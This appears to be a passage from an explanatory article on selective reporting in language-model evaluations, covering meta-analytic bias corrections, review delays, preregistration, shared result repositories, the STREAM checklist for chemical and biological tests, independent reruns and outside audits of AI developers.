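Dependence between results affects bias tests too. Five of the seven persuasion studies contributed two results each, and if such pairs tend to agree, Egger's p-value of 0.018 overstates the evidence. Analysts can account for this with a multilevel model, which gives results from the same study a shared component, as Strohmaier and colleagues did for mathematics learning. This approach handles dependence within studies, but it can't supply missing evidence about untested language models.

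### Results for models that have been replaced

Published reviews also describe an earlier generation of models. No one seems to have systematically measured the delay between a model's release and the publication of studies about it, but individual reviews give some idea of how long the last stage takes, from the literature search to publication. The table includes *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (2025), another review of exam accuracy.

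| Review | Search ended | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashti and colleagues | January 2025 | May 2026 | 16 months |
| Nouri and colleagues | February 2025 | November 2025 | 9 months |
| Hölbling and colleagues | May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |
| *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* | June 2025 | October 2025 | 4 months |

The primary studies had their own delays before that. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than three years before the dental review ranked it among the most accurate systems. In 16 months, at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, the best models improve by about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

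Differences between model versions can matter far more than publication bias. The 8-point gap between GPT-4 and OpenAI's later models in the meta-analysis of biomedical tests is more than four times the change that trim-and-fill made in the dental review. Because papers usually name the model, reviewers can group results by version. This makes the older results comparable with one another, but it doesn't provide scores for models released after the search.

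Delay also affects which studies appear first. Ilkka Tuomi, a critic of the ChatGPT learning research, told 404 Media that a decent study usually takes many months to set up and a year or more to publish. A review written soon after a model's release will therefore contain mostly studies that were quick to run. Wang and Fan's review included papers up to February 2025 and appeared that May, when ChatGPT was only two and a half years old. The gap between its cutoff and its publication was shorter than any in the table.

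Strohmaier and colleagues try to shorten the delay with a living meta-analysis. They plan to search for new studies at regular intervals, add them to the same statistical model and post each version on a preprint server. Earlier results stay in the analysis, so readers will still need to check how much of the average comes from old language models.

### Preprints, counts of directions and automatic extraction

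When corrections fail, reviewers can compare published papers with preprints, which have not yet gone through a journal. If journals prefer favourable results, published papers should report more favourable results than preprints. Hölbling and colleagues included preprints, then repeated their analysis with peer-reviewed studies alone. The result was much the same, which gives some reassurance that selection by journals did not distort it. But this comparison cannot detect results that researchers never wrote up, since these are missing from both groups. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* excludes preprints, so it cannot make the comparison.

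The studies often use such different measures that reviewers cannot pool their effects, but reviewers can still count how many results point in each direction. Suppose 18 of 20 published papers favour a method, compared with 12 of 20 preprints. The gap is 30 percentage points, but Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.065, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6.5% of the time. Counting directions discards the size and precision of each effect, so it needs many studies to detect even strong selection. It also cannot produce a corrected average.

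Reviewers can also use LLMEvalDB, a database of language-model scores that software extracts from research papers, to cover many more papers than they could read by hand. This reduces one kind of selection, since the software can record every score in a paper's tables and not only those in the abstract. The database could also help detect papers whose authors tuned their own method but not the competing methods. If a method scores consistently higher in its inventors' papers than in other people's under the same stated conditions, the reason may be selection or unequal effort.

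Finding more published studies does not recover unpublished results. In the earlier example, where true results average 70% and researchers report only those above 70%, the reported average is 74% whether a reviewer finds ten studies or a thousand. The 95% interval narrows from roughly 72% to 76% with ten studies to between 73.8% and 74.2% with a thousand, so the reviewer becomes much more certain of an average that is four percentage points too high.

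## Registration, complete reporting and independent reruns

Statistical corrections estimate the missing results from the published ones. Evaluators can avoid much of this guesswork by committing to a plan before they see any scores, publishing every score they obtain, or having an outsider run the tests. Each practice removes some of the selection that occurs before results reach the reader.

| Practice | Filters it can close | Selection that remains |
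|---|---|---|
| Preregistration: a researcher files a dated plan before collecting data | Configuration; benchmark and item, if the plan fixes them | Studies that nobody writes up |
| Registered Report: a journal accepts the plan before the results exist | The same, and study | Choice of questions |
| Complete reporting: evaluators publish every run and every item's result | Configuration, model version, benchmark, item | Runs that nobody recorded or submitted |
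| Independent reruns: an outsider runs a fixed set of models on a fixed set of tests | Benchmark; configuration, if the outsider fixes the settings first | Unreleased models; the outsider's own choices |

None of them controls what newspapers cover, although a published count of attempts gives reporters a denominator to quote.

### Preregistration and Registered Reports

A preregistered study has a public, dated plan that sets out its hypotheses, methods and analysis. Readers can compare the plan with the paper and see whether the authors changed a prompt or a scoring rule. But the authors can still abandon the study if they dislike the result.

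In a Registered Report, reviewers judge the question and the method before any data exist, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the modern format in 2013. The first examples appeared a year later in a special issue of *Social Psychology*, which Nosek and Lakens introduced in *Registered Reports*. Its 15 articles reported replications of well-known experiments, a kind of study that editors had often rejected.

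Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

If selection explained the whole gap, positive results would have to be about 30 times as likely as negative ones to appear in the ordinary literature, since (0.96/0.04) / (0.44/0.56) is 30.5. That is probably too high, because p-hacking can also turn negative results into positive ones in ordinary papers, and researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt. Replications do not explain much of the gap, because the study's preprint, *An excess of positive results*, reports that 50% of results were positive in Registered Reports that were not direct replications.

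Preregistration seems to do less when the journal has not promised to publish the results. The average share of positive results was 69% among 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68% among 193 similar studies with no registered plan. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The two comparisons counted positive results differently, so they do not prove that the journal's promise makes the difference, but their results are what one would expect if it did.

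### Registered plans for language models

Several teams registered language-model studies in 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each part of the test, the team put its predictions, exact prompts, pass marks and marking scripts in one file before collecting any data. Version-control software records every change to the file, and the testing program stops if the developer's service returns a different model from the one named in the plan.

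For *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, the team developed its methods on one set of data, wrote down 13 expected outcomes with numerical limits, and then scored the remaining data once. Nine outcomes fell within the limits. Without the written plan, the paper could have presented only those nine. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reported a worse result, that the language models it used as observers did not measure reliably.

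A plan also needs a date that outsiders can trust. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze its plan in a private repository on 26 October 2026 and printed the file's hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. Readers can use the hash to check a copy of the plan, but the paper acknowledges that no independent party recorded the date. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, used a public registry, but it guarantees only that the registration came before the preprint, not that it came before the analysis. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) is more explicit about timing. Its plan lists three training runs from before the freeze and ten from after it, and its log gives the date of every later change.

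### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

One objection to registration is that models change faster than researchers can register, review and carry out a plan. Another is that a released model is always available, so researchers cannot prove that they did not try the experiment before registering it.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a form of preregistration that relies on the frequent release of new models. Researchers settle their procedure on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the analysis on the first qualifying model released. They cannot have tuned a prompt to that model in advance because it was not yet available. With models from four companies eligible, the average wait would have been 14.5 days.

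Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. They asked how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none, and how often the second of two consecutive food diaries contained fewer calories, which should be half the time. They tried 11 configurations on up to 20 models. They counted a configuration as producing a false result if it labelled at least 3 of the 100 reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Most false results did not recur on the next model. This was true of 17 of 23 for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, just under three quarters in each case. In the part of the study that Thomas and colleagues had themselves registered, 6 of 7 did not recur.

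The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. Chance alone would put the share at 53% or more in about 31% of tests with 100 pairs. Configurations that produced a false result on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time, compared with 24% across all models and configurations, so most of these false results may have been noise. For the reviews, 26% recurred, compared with an overall rate of 12%, so some configurations pushed successive models in the same direction. Repeating a test on a new model is like drawing a fresh sample, which removes lucky results but not a bias that the old and new models share.

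The protocol suits claims about a method, such as whether a certain prompt improves accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how well a particular released model performs. Thomas and colleagues tested it on models used as research tools, not on benchmark scores. A researcher could still register five plans and write up only one, unless a journal had agreed to publish all five.

### Repositories that keep every run

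Evaluators can report a test completely without having predicted what they would do. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format and a public repository for evaluation results. Each record has fields for who ran the test, the model, the service used to access it, the settings, and how the score was calculated. An optional second file contains the prompt, answer and score for each item. By May 2026, the repository held more than 200,000 results.

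Two of its rules directly affect selection. Every run gets its own identifier, so a new result never replaces an old one, and nobody can edit a record after the repository accepts it. Maintainers handle errors by publishing visible corrections and retractions. The repository therefore keeps both of Llama-65B's conflicting MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8.

Item-level files can also expose faults that an average hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with the official records item by item. On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, so the average alone would have made a technical fault look like a weak model. The rerun produced real answers and a low but non-zero score.

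Contributors often lack the details that the format asks for. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined 101,955 results, many from this repository, and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. No record linked to a preregistered plan, although the software that compiled the records may have missed some.

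A repository also cannot contain runs that nobody submits. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that trust in an evaluation report depends on the developer being honest and complete. None of the three commercial services it reviewed signs its results cryptographically. A signature would expose an altered score but not a missing one. To detect missing scores, the testing software would have to number every run in a log that the developer could not edit.

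### STREAM and dangerous capabilities

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks. They want a low score when a test measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so selection may bias the reported results downward. An evaluator who tries few prompts, or reports the least effective one, makes the model look safer than it is.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and then proposed, in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. An assessor gives a report full, half or no credit on each criterion. Several criteria make selection easier to see. Under these, a report should give the number of items and, if the developer used only part of a test, explain how the developer chose them. It should identify the model version, the number of runs and the uncertainty, and give results under alternative conditions.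 It should also state whether the developer decided before or after the test which scores would be worrying.

The checklist scores only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well. It also covers only the evaluations that appear in a report, so it would not reveal one that the developer ran and left out.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, including eight in full. No report met the other seven even partly. No single test met as many as 16. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best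 in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

An unexplained choice between versions of a test can change a conclusion. On the version of a virology test that OpenAI chose, in which the model picks one correct answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI probably did not choose the easier version to hide the gain, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out.

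None of the three reports stated concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative list of results that would signal substantially higher risk than expected. The list would not bind them, and they could revise it as they learned more. OpenAI already sets such thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks but not how it would combine the results. A public list would also help readers notice missing results, for example when a developer names six tests beforehand and reports only five.

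The comparison covers only three reports, all older than STREAM, and the authors picked companies that already disclosed a lot. All three authors had also helped write the checklist. Their findings are weak evidence about the reports that accompany today's models, though the authors had the impression that reporting had been getting more detailed.

### Independent reruns

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a score from only one party. When an outside evaluator runs every model on every test in a fixed set, it supplies the missing scores, and the developer no longer decides which scores the public sees. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish results of this kind.

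The cost of reruns depends on the tests. GardenBench, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues designed to be cheap, tests models from seven companies on about 100 everyday tasks once a day and posts the scores on a public dashboard. A full run costs less than $50, so daily runs cost at most about $18,000 a year. Daily runs can also detect changes to a model after its release. In a trial in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI reported on 29 July that it had changed the model. In the second half of August, the three leading models often swapped places, which may only be ordinary variability between runs.

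Agent benchmarks are far more expensive. The project that spent $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks paid almost $500 per model on each benchmark, for a single run. If all nine benchmarks were as noisy as SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference would take about nine runs of each model on each benchmark and cost $360,000 in total. Few independent groups can afford that for every new model. Sharing results reduces the expense. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of agents or repeated runs.

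The evaluator still has to choose the models, the tests and the settings. An evaluator with a small budget may test only famous models. Dropping a benchmark once the leading models score near 100% also removes the comparison with weaker ones. Using identical settings for all models can be unfair too. Devstral-2 scored almost twice as high on SWE-bench Verified in one agent program as in another, so its score depends largely on which program the evaluator chooses. Letting each developer recommend settings avoids this problem but brings back some of the tuning. Evaluators can reduce these problems by publishing their rules before a new model arrives and reporting results under both the common and the recommended settings.

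Reruns also cover only models outsiders can use. They cannot recover the scores of discarded trial versions, which Arena's rules still allow developers to keep private.

### Outside assessors and the right to publish

Someone with access to a company's internal records could see those versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of January 2026, outside assessment of leading AI companies was voluntary and few developers took part. Public reporting was sparse, and its detail depended on what the assessor and the company had agreed. An audit does not prevent selective reporting if the company can withhold the findings.

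Some companies have promised to disclose results themselves. According to McCaslin and colleagues, OpenAI's policy commits it to publishing the scope of its tests and its capability evaluations for each risk category it tracks. Anthropic's policy promises "key information" about evaluation and deployment, which lets the company decide which information is key.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation METR nonpublic information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, so none of them could block an unwelcome finding. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers cannot tell where the gaps are. The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, with a guarantee that developers cannot stop publication.

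Detailed reports take more work and may expose security weaknesses or trade secrets, which could make companies less willing to report voluntarily. The companies that drop out may be those with the worst results, so the public would see only the assessments of the safer ones. Under STREAM, a developer can leave sensitive details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which adds its own statement to the report. That body could also confirm that the developer had reported every test it ran, without revealing any dangerous answers.
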